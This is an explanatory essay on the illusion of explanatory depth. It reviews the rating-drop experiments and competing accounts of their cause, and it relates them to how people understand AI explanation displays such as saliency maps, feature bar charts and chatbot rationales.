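# Why people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, and which of the causes AI explanation displays set off

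## What the illusion is and what AI explanation displays show

The illusion of explanatory depth is the mistaken belief that one can explain how something works in more depth than one actually can. A common example, which *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* also uses, is the flush toilet. People think they know how it works until somebody asks them to explain it, and then they tend to get little further than the handle. Their mechanistic understanding, the knowledge of how the parts of a thing interact to produce what it does, is limited. They usually have good functional understanding, which is knowledge of what the thing is for and how to use it.

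The Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002 and devised the procedure that most later studies have used. Researchers have since found the illusion beyond household devices, for natural phenomena, historical events and government policies. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, looked for it in children as young as kindergarten age. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, points out that people who think they already understand a medical treatment or a policy may turn down expert advice about it.

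Many AI systems now come with explanation displays, which are pictures, charts or paragraphs that developers add to help people understand why the system produced a particular output. A person who looks at one may understand the system or may only feel that they do. Which kinds of display encourage this illusion depends on what causes it. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) acknowledge in *Understanding, fast and shallow* that psychologists have reached no consensus on the cause.

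### The procedure, with a zipper

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants a rating scale from 1 to 7 by showing them illustrated explanations of a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7. A participant who later rated herself a 5 was therefore claiming that she could give a better explanation than the level 4 example.

She then rates how well she understands each of 48 items, including a can opener and a zipper. Willenbring has posted a copy of the list on a personal site, under the title *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)*. It also includes ball-point pens, nuclear reactors, the way the liver removes toxins from blood, and the way the US Supreme Court determines whether a law is constitutional. With 48 ratings to give and nothing to write down, she goes by feel. Say she gives the zipper a 5.

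The participant now has to write a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, showing how each step causes the next. If one of them is the zipper, she might write that the slider goes up and joins the teeth, which leaves out how it joins them. A full answer would be roughly as follows. The slider contains two channels that merge into one, and these tilt the two rows of teeth towards each other as they pass through. Each tooth has a bump on one face and a hollow on the other, and the tilt lets the bump on one tooth drop into the hollow of its neighbour from the opposite row. Once the rows straighten out again, no tooth can turn far enough to escape. When the slider moves down, a wedge between the channels pushes the rows apart. Someone who has used zippers all her life may know that moving the slider up closes her jacket without knowing any of the steps in between.

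She rates the zipper again. Ylikoski (2009) explains in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that participants re-rate the knowledge they had when they gave their first rating. If she now answers 3, she has decided that her original 5 was too high, not that she has forgotten something. Nobody has corrected her or given her any new facts about zippers, so the revision comes from her own attempt to explain. The fall from 5 to 3 is the rating drop, the standard measure of the illusion.

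Next she answers a diagnostic question that a person can get right only by understanding the mechanism, and she re-rates her initial knowledge. For a zipper, the question might be why the teeth hold when someone pulls the two sides of the jacket apart but open easily when the slider comes down (an invented example). Then she reads a short expert explanation and rates her initial knowledge one last time. By the end she has judged that knowledge by feel, against her own written explanation, against the question and against the expert's text.

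Later researchers often stop after the explanation. Wilson's description of the standard procedure includes only the core steps of rating, explaining and re-rating.

### What Rozenblit and Keil found

In Studies 1 to 6, participants rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than before. According to Ylikoski's summary, their ratings dropped strongly each time they re-rated themselves, and they were often shocked at their own ignorance.

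For the size of the effect there is one useful figure. Johnson and colleagues took the means and standard deviations from Studies 2 and 3 and, as Gaviria and Corredor report, arrived at Cohen's *d* of 0.49. This statistic expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the scores:

*d* = (average first rating − average second rating) / standard deviation

The average rating fell by about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average second rating is lower than roughly 69% of the first ratings. Gaviria and Corredor calculated that a study would need 64 participants per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about this size. The average doesn't show whether most participants lowered their ratings a little or some lowered them a lot.

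Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, later repeated the procedure with participants recruited online. Fifty of them rated how well they understood five devices, including a zipper, then explained the devices and rated their understanding again. Another 49 did the same with mental disorders. Across both groups, the average rating fell from 3.59 to 3.03 (a *d* of about 0.4), even though it started below the middle of the scale. Ratings fell further for devices than for disorders.

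In a second experiment by Zeveney and Marsh, a hundred participants rated their understanding of eight mental disorders before and after a task. Half explained each disorder, and the other half listed as many of its characteristics as they could. The explainers' ratings fell from 2.98 to 2.31, while the listers' ratings barely changed, from 2.97 to 3.02. Time, effort and being asked again were therefore not enough to lower the ratings; participants had to attempt an explanation. The experiment covered only mental disorders, which people rate low to begin with, so the test would be stronger if it included everyday devices such as zippers.

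Rozenblit and Keil also used this method to test people's knowledge of facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. The ratings for these fell little or not at all. If this difference holds up, something about explanations in particular misleads people. Much of the disagreement over causes depends on whether the difference holds up.

An inherent weakness of the rating drop is that it compares two self-reports, neither of which tests knowledge. A participant whose rating falls from 5 to 3 may deserve a 2 or a 4. The diagnostic question provides an outside check, which matters even more for AI systems.

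### Three displays

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels to photographs. If it labels a photo "kingfisher", a heat map, or saliency map, shows the same photo with red over the regions that most affected the label and blue over those that hardly affected it. The red might cover the bird's beak and a patch of water below it, but the map doesn't show what the classifier did with either.

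Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant's risk of default at 45%, against an average of 20% for all applicants, and the lender refuses the loan. A feature bar chart splits the 25-point gap among the inputs: 15 points for debt relative to income, 12 for two late payments, and minus 2 for a long spell in the same job. In many such charts these amounts are Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. The chart shows only the inputs and their amounts, not the steps by which the model combined them.

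Last, someone asks a chatbot which of two phone contracts costs less over two years. It picks contract B. Below the answer is a rationale, a verbal explanation that a language model gives for its own answer. In a short paragraph, the chatbot explains that B has a joining fee of £30, but its monthly charge is £3 lower, which saves £72 over 24 months. The paragraph gives reasons in connected prose, but it is further output from the same model and not a direct record of the computation that led to "B".

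### The subject and the model

While a zipper gives people one thing to understand, each of these displays gives them two, and it is easy to shift between the two without noticing.

In the loan case, there are two things to understand. One is the subject matter, or why lending to this person is risky. For example, heavy debts leave little slack if her income falls. The other is the model, or how the program got from an application form to 45%. Ylikoski's account of understanding helps to separate the two. He treats understanding as an ability rather than a feeling. A person who understands something knows what depends on what, and so can answer questions about what would happen if things were different. One such question is whether the applicant would be more likely to repay the loan if she paid off half her debts. Another is what score the model would give if the form showed half the debt.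 An experienced banker can answer the first question without ever having seen the model, but might be surprised by the answer to the second. Perhaps the score does not change until debt falls below some threshold, or perhaps late payments count heavily only for younger applicants. The bars for one applicant would look the same either way. Conversely, the engineer who built the model may know its workings thoroughly and have no idea why late payments predict default.

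The heat map can lead to the same mistake. A birdwatcher sees red on the beak and correctly thinks that kingfishers have long, dagger-like bills, but this is knowledge about birds that she already had. The red on the water is more troubling, because it suggests that the classifier might label any small bird above a pond a kingfisher. One way to find out whether she understands the classifier is to show her a new photo of a kingfisher on a dry branch and ask which label the program will produce. This prediction test checks understanding of a model in the way the diagnostic question checks understanding of a zipper. It is a good check but an incomplete one because, as Ylikoski observes, a person may be able to predict what a thing will do without being able to explain why.

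Understanding the subject and understanding the model are hardest to separate in the chatbot example, because the rationale is entirely about phone contracts. The user can check the sum, find it correct, and understand why B is cheaper without knowing whether the sum produced the answer. A language model biased towards the last option in a question could output "B" and then the same paragraph. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the model's output, so a rationale can be right about the contracts but unfaithful to the model.

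"How well do you understand this decision?" is a poor question to use when running Rozenblit and Keil's procedure on AI displays. The banker could answer 6 because she knows about loans, and if her rating fell after she tried to explain the decision, the drop might also reflect her understanding of loans rather than of the model. It would be better to ask her how well she understands how the model gets from the form to the score, have her write out the steps, ask for a new rating, and then test whether she can predict the score for a new applicant.

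The existing psychology experiments that try to separate the causes of the illusion used things like pens, zippers and public policies. The claim that a given cause also affects people looking at feature bars is an inference until somebody tests that.

### Four views of the cause

The first view, which Keil (2003) defends in *Folkscience*, is that explanations have properties that other kinds of knowledge lack, and these make it hard for people to check in their heads how well they understand a mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues for the second view, that people who are asked "how does this work?" answer an easier question and rate how well they know what the thing is for and how to operate it. The third view is that people mistake something else for their own understanding, either fluency (the felt ease of taking information in) or the knowledge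 they can easily get from experts, search engines and now AI systems. The fourth view is that the illusion is a case of people's general overconfidence about what they know. Its supporters can point to Meyers et al. (2023), who found in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things.

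## First view: explaining a mechanism is hard to check in one's own head

People rate their understanding of a zipper by consulting a feeling, which Ylikoski calls the sense of understanding, rather than by going through everything they know about zippers. Following Keil, he treats this feeling as a useful signal. It gives people the confidence to try things and lets them stop looking for more once they know enough. Fully understanding almost anything would take a huge amount of time, and people can drive a car without understanding its gearbox, so the signal is useful even though it is sometimes wrong.

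Rozenblit and Keil think people's sense of what they know is fairly accurate for most kinds of knowledge but goes wrong for explanations in particular, because explanations are hard to check. A person can find out whether she knows the capital of Australia by silently trying to recall it, which takes a second or two. To find out whether she can explain a zipper, she would have to compose the explanation, and people hardly ever do that before deciding that they understand. They rely on the feeling of understanding instead, and Rozenblit and Keil proposed that four features of explanations inflate it. People can see many of a mechanism's parts, they mistake a grasp of the whole for a grasp of the details, they have no clear idea of what a finished explanation looks like, and they rarely give one.

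*The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes how much people can miss without noticing. People asked to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may name only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly. People can also hold contradictory beliefs without discomfort. A child may be certain that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird, and that penguins can't fly. Students who think they have understood a passage deeply have often overlooked outright contradictions in it. A missing step is probably harder to notice than a contradiction, because a contradiction gives the reader two statements to compare.

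### Parts in view

Suppose somebody picks up a hand-turned can opener and wonders how it works. She squeezes the handles and sees a sharp wheel come down on the lid. She turns the key and sees a toothed wheel grip the underside of the rim and rotate the can, so that the sharp wheel cuts along the edge. Within a few seconds she has a decent explanation, but most of it came from the opener in her hand rather than from memory.

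Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people lose track of this difference and mistake what they can work out while looking at a thing for knowledge stored in their heads. A participant in the experiment sees only the words "can opener" on a list. She remembers that she has never had trouble following what a can opener does, and concludes that she could explain it. When she then has to write the explanation without one in front of her, she discovers how much she had relied on looking at it.

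Nothing similar happens with capital cities. A photograph of the parliament building in Canberra does not contain the word "Canberra", so looking harder at it won't help a person who doesn't remember the name.

Procedures fit this explanation less neatly, because a cook also relies on what is in front of her. The boiling water reminds her to put the pasta in, and the colander by the sink reminds her to drain it. But when she says she can cook pasta, she means only that she can do it in a kitchen, where those reminders will be present. Her confidence and the task therefore depend on the same surroundings. The can opener's owner, however, feels confident because the object is there and then has to explain it without the object. This is an inference from Rozenblit and Keil's proposal, and it suggests that a cook might overrate how well she could write the recipe down for a stranger.

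Seeing a mechanism's parts can't be the only reason people overestimate how well they understand it. They also overestimate how well they understand earthquakes, even though they can't see what happens inside a fault.

### Levels of analysis

Most mechanisms have parts that are themselves mechanisms. In Ylikoski's example of a car's brakes, one can describe what the brakes do in general terms, then what the brake lines and brake pads do, and then what their parts do. These nested layers are the levels of analysis.

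At the top level, pressing the pedal slows the car. One level down, the pedal pushes fluid through the brake lines, the fluid squeezes the pads against a disc that turns with the wheel, and friction slows the disc. Plenty of drivers know this much, and it is real knowledge. But it does not explain how one foot can stop something that weighs more than a tonne. Part of the answer is that the fluid presses equally hard on every square centimetre it touches:

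force on a piston = pressure of the fluid × area of the piston

If the piston behind the pedal has an area of 4 square centimetres and the piston at the wheel has an area of 20 (invented figures), the fluid pushes the wheel's piston with five times the force that the pedal put in, but moves it only a fifth as far. The next level of explanation is why the system needs a liquid. A gas would shrink under pressure, so much of the pedal's movement would go into squeezing it. This is why a brake pedal feels spongy when air gets into the lines.

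A driver who learns about the brake fluid and pads gets a pleasant jolt of insight. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that she then assumes, without checking, that she also understands the levels below. Keil says that people routinely get false "rushes" of insight when their understanding has not increased. The driver's insight is real, but she overestimates how far down it reaches.

Keil's discussion of framework theories helps to explain why nothing corrects her. Developmental psychologists use the term for a broad set of expectations about a whole domain, such as the expectation that physical things move because something pushes them. Keil remarks that such frameworks may be coherent simply because they contain so little. Somebody who believes that the pedal pushes something, which pushes something else, which grips the wheel, has a story with no contradictions or obvious gaps. The more details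 she tried to add, the more chances she would have to get stuck.

Rozenblit and Keil's claim about levels is close to the second view of the illusion and easy to confuse with it. If *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* is right, the driver has been rating how well she can use her brakes. In Rozenblit and Keil's version, she may have understood that the question was about the mechanism, but she knows some of it and overestimates how much more she knows.

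Facts don't have levels in this sense. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia isn't missing a deeper layer of that fact. A recipe does break down into smaller steps. "Boil the water" includes filling a pan and lighting the hob, but a cook who can do the large step can usually do the small ones too. Why salt raises the boiling point of water is a further level, but it is chemistry that cooks don't need. The plot of a film falls between these cases and a mechanism. A person may remember that the thieves got into the vault and wrongly assume that she remembers how.

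### No definite end

Before starting, a person explaining a cylinder lock has no clear picture of what the finished explanation would look like. She might say that the right key lets the barrel turn and the wrong key doesn't. She might add that the key pushes up pins inside the lock. A fuller explanation would say that each pin is in two pieces, that springs hold the pins down across the edge of the barrel, and that only the right key lifts every pin so that the gap between its two pieces lines up with that edge. Then nothing crosses the edge and the barrel can turn. She could stop at any of these points and feel that she had answered the question.

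This makes it hard for her to test herself. To judge whether she would succeed, she has to compare what she knows with what a good answer contains, but if she already knew that, she would not need the test. If she has never heard that the pins come in two pieces, she does not notice that her explanation leaves this out.

Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that even scientific explanations are always incomplete. Any event has many causes, each of which operates only under certain conditions, and only a being who knew every variable and every condition could understand the event completely. If that is right, no explanation of a lock has a natural stopping point, and people who explain locks to one another stop where it suits them. Ylikoski thinks scientists are worse off than Rozenblit and Keil's participants, because the participants eventually got an expert's text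 to compare with their own and a scientist working on an open problem has no such text.

The crossbow examples gave participants some idea of what the rating scale meant, but could not show them how many steps an explanation of a lock or a zipper needs. Each participant therefore had to guess what a 4 meant for every other item on the list.

People can easily tell when they have finished recalling a capital city, a recipe or the plot of a film. The capital is a single name, a pasta recipe ends with serving the pasta, and a film has a last scene. Someone who can't remember how a film ends knows that she can't, because she knows it had an ending.

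### Few past failures

A child might touch the back of an old refrigerator and ask why it is warm. The parent says that the motor gets hot, and the child is satisfied. The motor does give off heat, but much of the warmth is heat that the refrigerator has taken out of the food and released into the kitchen. This may be the only time in thirty years of owning refrigerators that the parent has explained one, and she thinks she did well.

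Rozenblit and Keil say that people give explanations so rarely that they have little information about their past successes and failures. The parent's case suggests that they may also learn little from the explanations they do give. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces overconfidence, but that life seldom provides such feedback. Some kinds of experience make people more confident without making them more accurate. This research is about overconfidence in general, so applying it to explanations is an inference, though a natural one. Someone who explains refrigerators to polite listeners every week might become more confident without getting any better at explaining them.

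People get more feedback on other kinds of knowledge. Someone who makes pasta once a week can taste whether she has overcooked it. People test their knowledge of capital cities in school, quizzes and crosswords, where the answer is right or wrong and somebody usually tells them which. If they get the ending wrong when describing a film, a friend who has seen it will object.

Ylikoski thinks that even scientists get less practice at explaining than one would expect. Journals give detailed instructions on presenting data and methods but none on presenting explanations, which authors often leave implicit in the discussion section. Science students are not formally trained to explain either. Ylikoski suggests that making explanations more explicit might help people judge their own understanding, because it would address two problems, that people rarely give explanations and that explanations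 have no definite end. When he wrote in 2009, he had no experiments to support this, and he saw some reason for pessimism because research on reading comprehension had found that it is not easy to teach people to judge how well they have understood a text.

### Facts, procedures and film plots

If the four features cause the illusion, kinds of knowledge that lack them should show little or no rating drop. Rozenblit and Keil's Studies 7 to 9, on facts, procedures and film plots, support this prediction. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, report that the drop was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and film plots than for devices.

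Meyers et al. describe knowledge of capital cities as seemingly immune to the illusion, but according to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's summary, people overrate their knowledge of facts a little. One possible reason is that a person can feel strongly that she knows the capital of Kazakhstan and then be unable to recall the name.

The absence of a drop for procedures is the most useful result because it rules out some simpler causes. The number of steps alone can't be what misleads people, since cooking pasta has several steps in a fixed order. So does making an international phone call, which *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives as another example of something people judge better than mechanisms. Cause and effect alone can't be what misleads them either, since film plots are full of causes and effects. If remembering a causal chain were enough to produce the illusion, film plots should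 have produced a drop about as large as the one for can openers.

This is good evidence that mechanisms are unusual, but much weaker evidence for any of the four features, because facts, procedures and film plots differ from mechanisms in all four at once. They also differ in other ways, including what the rating means. People can understand a zipper to many different degrees, but rating how well they know the capital of Australia is closer to estimating how likely they are to recall its name. A drop from 5 to 3 may therefore mean something quite different for the capital than for the zipper.

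Another is how often people have to produce the knowledge in the form the experiment asks for. People normally explain how to do something by listing the steps, so written procedures are familiar, but hardly anyone has written down how a zipper works. This fits the four-feature account, since it is more or less the point about few past failures. However, it means that one of the four features alone could explain the overestimation.

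Mills and Keil looked for the same contrast in children. They tested 48 children in each of kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, or roughly ages five, seven and nine. In one study the children judged how well they understood devices, and in the other how well they knew procedures. The second and fourth graders showed a clear illusion for devices, but the illusion did not appear for procedures. The contrast is therefore present by about age seven.

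The kindergartners' results are harder to interpret, because a rating drops only if the person notices that her explanation was poor. A five-year-old who says that a toaster works "because it gets hot" and then gives herself the same high rating may have a larger illusion than a nine-year-old whose rating fell by two points. Relying on self-ratings is therefore riskiest with young children. One way around this problem is to have adults rate the children's explanations, as Mills and Keil also did.

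### What people notice when they explain

Rozenblit and Keil's account implies that writing an explanation lowers people's ratings of their understanding because it provides what was missing before. The writer has no object to look at, has to explain the mechanism at least one level down, and ends up with a text whose gaps she can see. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, examined which features of people's own explanations lead them to lower their ratings.

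In one study using the usual procedure, 51 students at Lehigh University rated how well they understood five devices from Rozenblit and Keil's list, explained how the devices worked, and then rated their understanding again. Their average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54.

Wilson and Marsh also reported how many students moved in each direction, which an average conceals:

| Device | Lowered their rating | Kept it the same | Raised it |
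|---|---|---|---|
| Zipper | 65% | 20% | 16% |
| Piano keys | 59% | 29% | 12% |
| Car ignition | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Can opener | 41% | 39% | 20% |
| Flush toilet | 39% | 29% | 31% |

Most students lowered their ratings for the zipper, piano keys and car ignition. For the flush toilet, nearly a third raised theirs, and the average drop was not statistically significant. Some of this is probably random variation between the two ratings. But a person who doesn't know when an explanation is complete can also write three sentences about a toilet, feel that she has covered everything, and conclude that she knew more than she had thought. This suggests that explaining, which exposes the illusion in many people, may strengthen it in a few.

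After explaining all five devices, the students estimated, for each explanation, what percentage of the possible information they had produced and what percentage of what they had written was accurate. They also rated how far they agreed that they had included all the big, important parts and all the small details, and that the parts and details they had included were correct. Two coders separately counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning the places where one part acts on another, and settled their differences by discussion. The average explanation contained about four causal links.

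Ratings fell further when students thought their explanations were less complete, when they thought they had left out big parts, and when the explanations contained fewer causal links. Wilson and Marsh fitted a statistical model to estimate the contribution of each while holding the others constant. The drop was about 0.23 points larger when a student judged her explanation 10 percentage points less complete, about 0.26 larger when she agreed one point less that she had included the big parts, and about 0.06 larger when the explanation had one fewer causal link. Small details made no detectable difference, and neither did students' judgments of accuracy, whether of the whole explanation, its big parts or its details.

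It is a little odd that people judge their understanding by whether an explanation is complete and not by whether it is true. Wilson and Marsh suggest that people may assume that whatever they wrote is accurate, in which case accuracy would not help them judge their understanding. On average, the students thought that 59% of what they had written was accurate but that they had produced only 43% of the possible information. There may also be a statistical reason. Students who thought they had included the big parts tended strongly to think they had got those parts right (the correlation was 0.80). When two judgements are this closely correlated, it is hard to separate their effects, so accuracy may matter more than these results suggest.

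The findings on completeness give some support to Rozenblit and Keil's account, in which people don't sense that something is missing from their understanding until they try to explain the mechanism. But people also seem to have a rough standard for when an explanation is finished, which is that it should include all the big parts. The end of an explanation may therefore be less indefinite than Rozenblit and Keil suggested. Still, someone who does not know how a can opener works has to decide for herself which parts are the big ones, and Wilson and Marsh say it is an open question how she does that.

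The direction of cause is also unclear. The students judged how complete their explanations were only after re-rating their understanding, and without being able to look back at what they had written. A student who had just lowered her zipper rating from 5 to 3 might conclude that her explanation must have been incomplete. Wilson and Marsh acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely. The count of causal links is less open to this objection, because coders did the counting and the student had already written the explanation when she re-rated herself. But the statistical evidence is weakest for the links, and a student who knew less about the device to begin with may both write fewer links and lose more confidence.

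Zeveney and Marsh's results for listers had already suggested that being asked twice is not enough to lower ratings. Wilson and Marsh add modest further evidence, because the size of the fall in their study depended on what people had written. We would have no reason to expect this if people had merely grown more cautious the second time.

### Which features have experimenters varied?

An experimenter can show that a feature causes the illusion only by changing that feature and nothing else. By this standard, the support for Rozenblit and Keil's account is weaker than its fame suggests. Their Studies 7 to 9 changed the kind of knowledge, which changed all four features at once. Wilson and Marsh changed nothing and looked for relationships among the things their students did.

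The evidence on visible parts goes a little further, because Rozenblit and Keil also compared devices by how many of their parts a user can see. But these were existing devices, and those with visible parts may differ from those with hidden parts in other ways, such as how often people handle them. A more direct test would be to give half the participants a can opener to play with for a minute, take it away, and then ask everyone to rate how well they understand can openers. If Rozenblit and Keil are right, the participants who held the opener should overrate their understanding by more. They might also learn something in that minute, so the experimenter would also need to score participants' written explanations.

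Rozenblit and Keil claim that people mistake understanding at one level of analysis for understanding at the next. The experiments that come closest to testing this reword the question to ask specifically about physical parts. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz ran one of these, and they take their result as evidence for the second view, that people had been rating their knowledge of function. A more direct test would teach participants something at one level and then ask about a lower one. For example, half of them might learn how the fluid carries the push of the pedal to the brake pads. Everyone would then rate how well they understood why the force at the wheel is larger than the force at the pedal, which nobody had been taught. If Rozenblit and Keil are right, the lesson should raise these ratings even though it did not contain the answer.

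The lack of a definite end would be the easiest of the four to vary. An experimenter could tell half the participants, before their first rating, that a good explanation of a cylinder lock has six steps and mentions four parts. They would then know roughly what to produce without learning any of the steps. Their first ratings should be lower than the other participants' ratings, and should drop less later. Wilson and Marsh's results make this worth trying because they suggest that people respond to missing parts once they have a sense of how many there should be.

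To find out whether it matters that people rarely explain things, an experimenter would have to train them. One group could spend a few weeks explaining household devices and getting immediate corrections, while another spent the same time reading good explanations of the same devices. Both groups would then rate their understanding of devices that neither had studied. The devices would have to be new because practice at explaining locks also teaches people about locks. For Rozenblit and Keil's explanation to hold, the practice would have to make people better judges of how well they can explain something they haven't practiced on, such as a refrigerator.

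That last feature also best fits an awkward finding from Meyers et al., that explaining one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. People who find a missing step in a text about zippers should learn nothing about the parts, levels or length of a good explanation of something else. But if they have rarely watched themselves fail to explain something, a single failure could reasonably make them doubt their ability to explain in general.

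## Second view: people rate their grasp of names and purposes

On the second view, a participant who rates her understanding of a zipper at 5 is answering an easier question, such as whether she knows its name, its purpose or roughly what it does, without considering its mechanism. Her 5 may be a fair answer to that question. It looks like overconfidence only because she then has to explain how the slider and teeth work.

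Jeffrey Zemla and Daniel Corral, who argue for this view in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, call the swap attribute substitution, which means answering a simpler question in place of a complex one. They point out that ordinary English encourages it. Someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work.

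Purposes also seem to come to mind more easily than mechanisms. In research that Zemla and Corral review, Deborah Kelemen found that first and second graders tended to accept explanations such as rocks being pointy so that animals won't sit on them. Adults make similar mistakes when they have little time to think. When Joo, Yousif and Keil asked adults what someone asking a "why" question really wants to know, the adults preferred to reword questions about human-made objects as questions about function. People may not interpret "how" questions the same way, since "why" suggests a purpose more strongly.

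The second view requires only that people misread whether an experimenter is asking about function or mechanism. They may still understand the difference, and McCarthy, Courtney and Keil describe people as acutely sensitive to it. If people are misreading the question, a clearer one should remove most of the rating drop.

### Asking about physical workings

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this by changing the wording of the first rating. Rozenblit and Keil had asked participants to rate "how well you feel you understand each one", which doesn't specify what aspect of the object to consider. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave that instruction to some of 83 Binghamton University students and asked the others how deeply they understood the objects' physical-mechanical workings. The list had 15 objects, but the study tested only the zipper and a manual air pump. The students later explained both, answered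 a diagnostic question about each (for the pump, how pulling the handle gets air into the chamber) and rated their understanding again after each step.

The researchers had decided in advance to measure the drop from the first rating to the one after the diagnostic question. Reading the physical-mechanical wording reduced this drop by a little over half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.60). Here *d* is the gap between the two groups' drops, not the size of the illusion. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that the illusion disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

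There is a problem with the statistics behind the 0.60. The experiment had four groups, because half of the students with each wording also did an extra exercise. In a comparison of this kind, the number of observations is the error degrees of freedom (a figure that researchers report with the test) plus the number of groups:

observations = 127 + 4 = 131

The separate tests for the zipper and the air pump imply 65 and 66 observations, or 131 in total, from only 83 students, so the combined test must have treated each student's drop for each device as if it came from a different person. A student who overrates her knowledge of zippers probably overrates her knowledge of pumps too, so two drops from her carry less information than one drop each from two students. The combined test therefore makes the result look more certain than it is.

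The tests for single devices don't have this problem, and both show the effect. The difference between the wordings was 0.52 standard deviations for the zipper (*p* = .020) and 0.73 for the air pump (*p* = .004). However, 83 students and two devices should have produced 166 drops, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz don't explain why 35 are missing.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz think that the new wording stopped students from rating their knowledge of the zipper's function, which would support the second view. But the words "physical-mechanical workings" might instead have made students try to picture the inside of a zipper and notice that they couldn't. In that case, they had understood the original question, and the new wording only made them check their answers. This would fit the first view, on which people skip the check because it is laborious. Researchers could test this by giving a third group Rozenblit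 and Keil's wording plus an instruction to test themselves silently before each rating. If the drop in their ratings shrank as much as it did with the physical-mechanical wording, there would be little reason to think that anyone had misread the question.

After the first rating, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had some students describe what a zipper or a pump looks like, and had others list things that are similar to it but lack some crucial feature, and compare them. The researchers expected the comparison to lead to deeper explanations. Instead, ratings dropped more among the students who made the comparison, especially for the zipper. Their lists for the zipper often contained buttons, Velcro and staples, which also hold things together, but they seldom said how a zipper does so. So the students seem to have thought first of a zipper's purpose. This is weak evidence about the ratings, because the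 students made the lists after giving their first rating.

### Abstract and concrete thinking

Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla (2010) offered a broader version of the idea in *Missing the Trees for the Forest*. People can think about the same thing more abstractly or more concretely. A commuter might think of her morning drive as getting to the office, or as releasing the brake, checking the mirror and pulling out. The abstract description keeps the purpose and leaves out the steps. If people think about devices abstractly when they rate their understanding of them, they will have the purpose and general outline in mind but not the parts.

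Zemla and Corral describe two of the experiments. In one, some participants rated how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others rated how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. The second group gave lower ratings and showed a smaller illusion. This result closely resembles Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's and is open to the same doubt, since mentioning parts may make people think harder about them.

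In the other experiment, participants first did an exercise unrelated to the devices they would later rate. They explained either why or how they do things such as getting dressed, driving a car and backing up a computer. Explaining why was meant to make them think abstractly, and explaining how was meant to make them think concretely. The exercise changed the size of the rating drop but had no detectable effect on the first ratings.

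This result is hard to explain on the second view. If the first ratings were about the same in both groups, the drops must have differed mainly because the second ratings did. But on the second view, participants make the mistake in their first rating, when they have purposes in mind and have not yet tried to explain anything.

Zemla and Corral suggest two reasons why the first ratings didn't move. Describing how to drive a car means listing what the driver does, which may not have led anyone to think about engines. The participants had also seen a detailed example of a mechanistic explanation, so they should have known what they were rating. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither explains why the exercise changed the drop in ratings. Perhaps it affected how people wrote their explanations, or how harshly they judged them afterwards. In either case, the frame of mind would act after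 the first ratings, whereas the second view requires it to change those ratings.

### Mechanism questions about other things

Zemla and Corral tried a different way of getting people to think about mechanisms. Their first experiment used photographs of devices, some of which showed parts that people might not have recognised. Seeing an unfamiliar part is evidence that one doesn't understand the device, so it could lower a rating without changing how anyone read the question. In Experiment 2 they replaced the pictures with true-or-false statements about unrelated matters.

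The participants, 381 undergraduates, rated how well they understood 41 devices, from staplers to air fryers. Alongside each rating, one group judged a statement about a mechanism, such as the false claim that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Another group judged statements about functions, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. A third group only gave ratings. No statement mentioned any of the 41 devices, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

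| Statements that students judged | Students | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| About mechanisms | 121 | 4.84 |
| About functions | 125 | 5.10 |
| None | 135 | 5.11 |

The students who had judged mechanism statements rated their understanding lower than the function group did (*p* = .03) and lower than the group with no statements did (*p* = .023). These tests treat each student as one observation, so they avoid the problem in Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's combined test. The mechanism group also gave lower ratings than the function group for 36 of the 41 devices. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same students rated all the devices. A group that happened to contain more cautious people would give lower ratings for most of them.

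The other two groups gave nearly identical ratings, which is the most interesting part of the result for the second view. Thinking about functions may have left ratings unchanged because people were already thinking about functions. Zemla and Corral raise this possibility but warn against drawing strong conclusions from the absence of a difference. Alternatively, the function statements may have been so easy that they didn't change how anyone thought.

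The mechanism group's average rating differed from the others' by only 0.26 points, about a seventh of the standard deviation of the ratings. Among the Lehigh students in Wilson and Marsh's study, trying to explain devices lowered the average rating by 0.69 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different students and devices, but we would expect a larger gap if people normally rate functions and the statements had switched everyone to rating mechanisms. Either the statements switched only some people, or confusion about the question accounts for only part of the illusion.

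Zemla and Corral also discuss a rival explanation. The mechanism statements were harder, so a student who has just had to guess about serotonin and dozens of similar claims may lose confidence in general and lower all her ratings, even if she still understands the question the same way.

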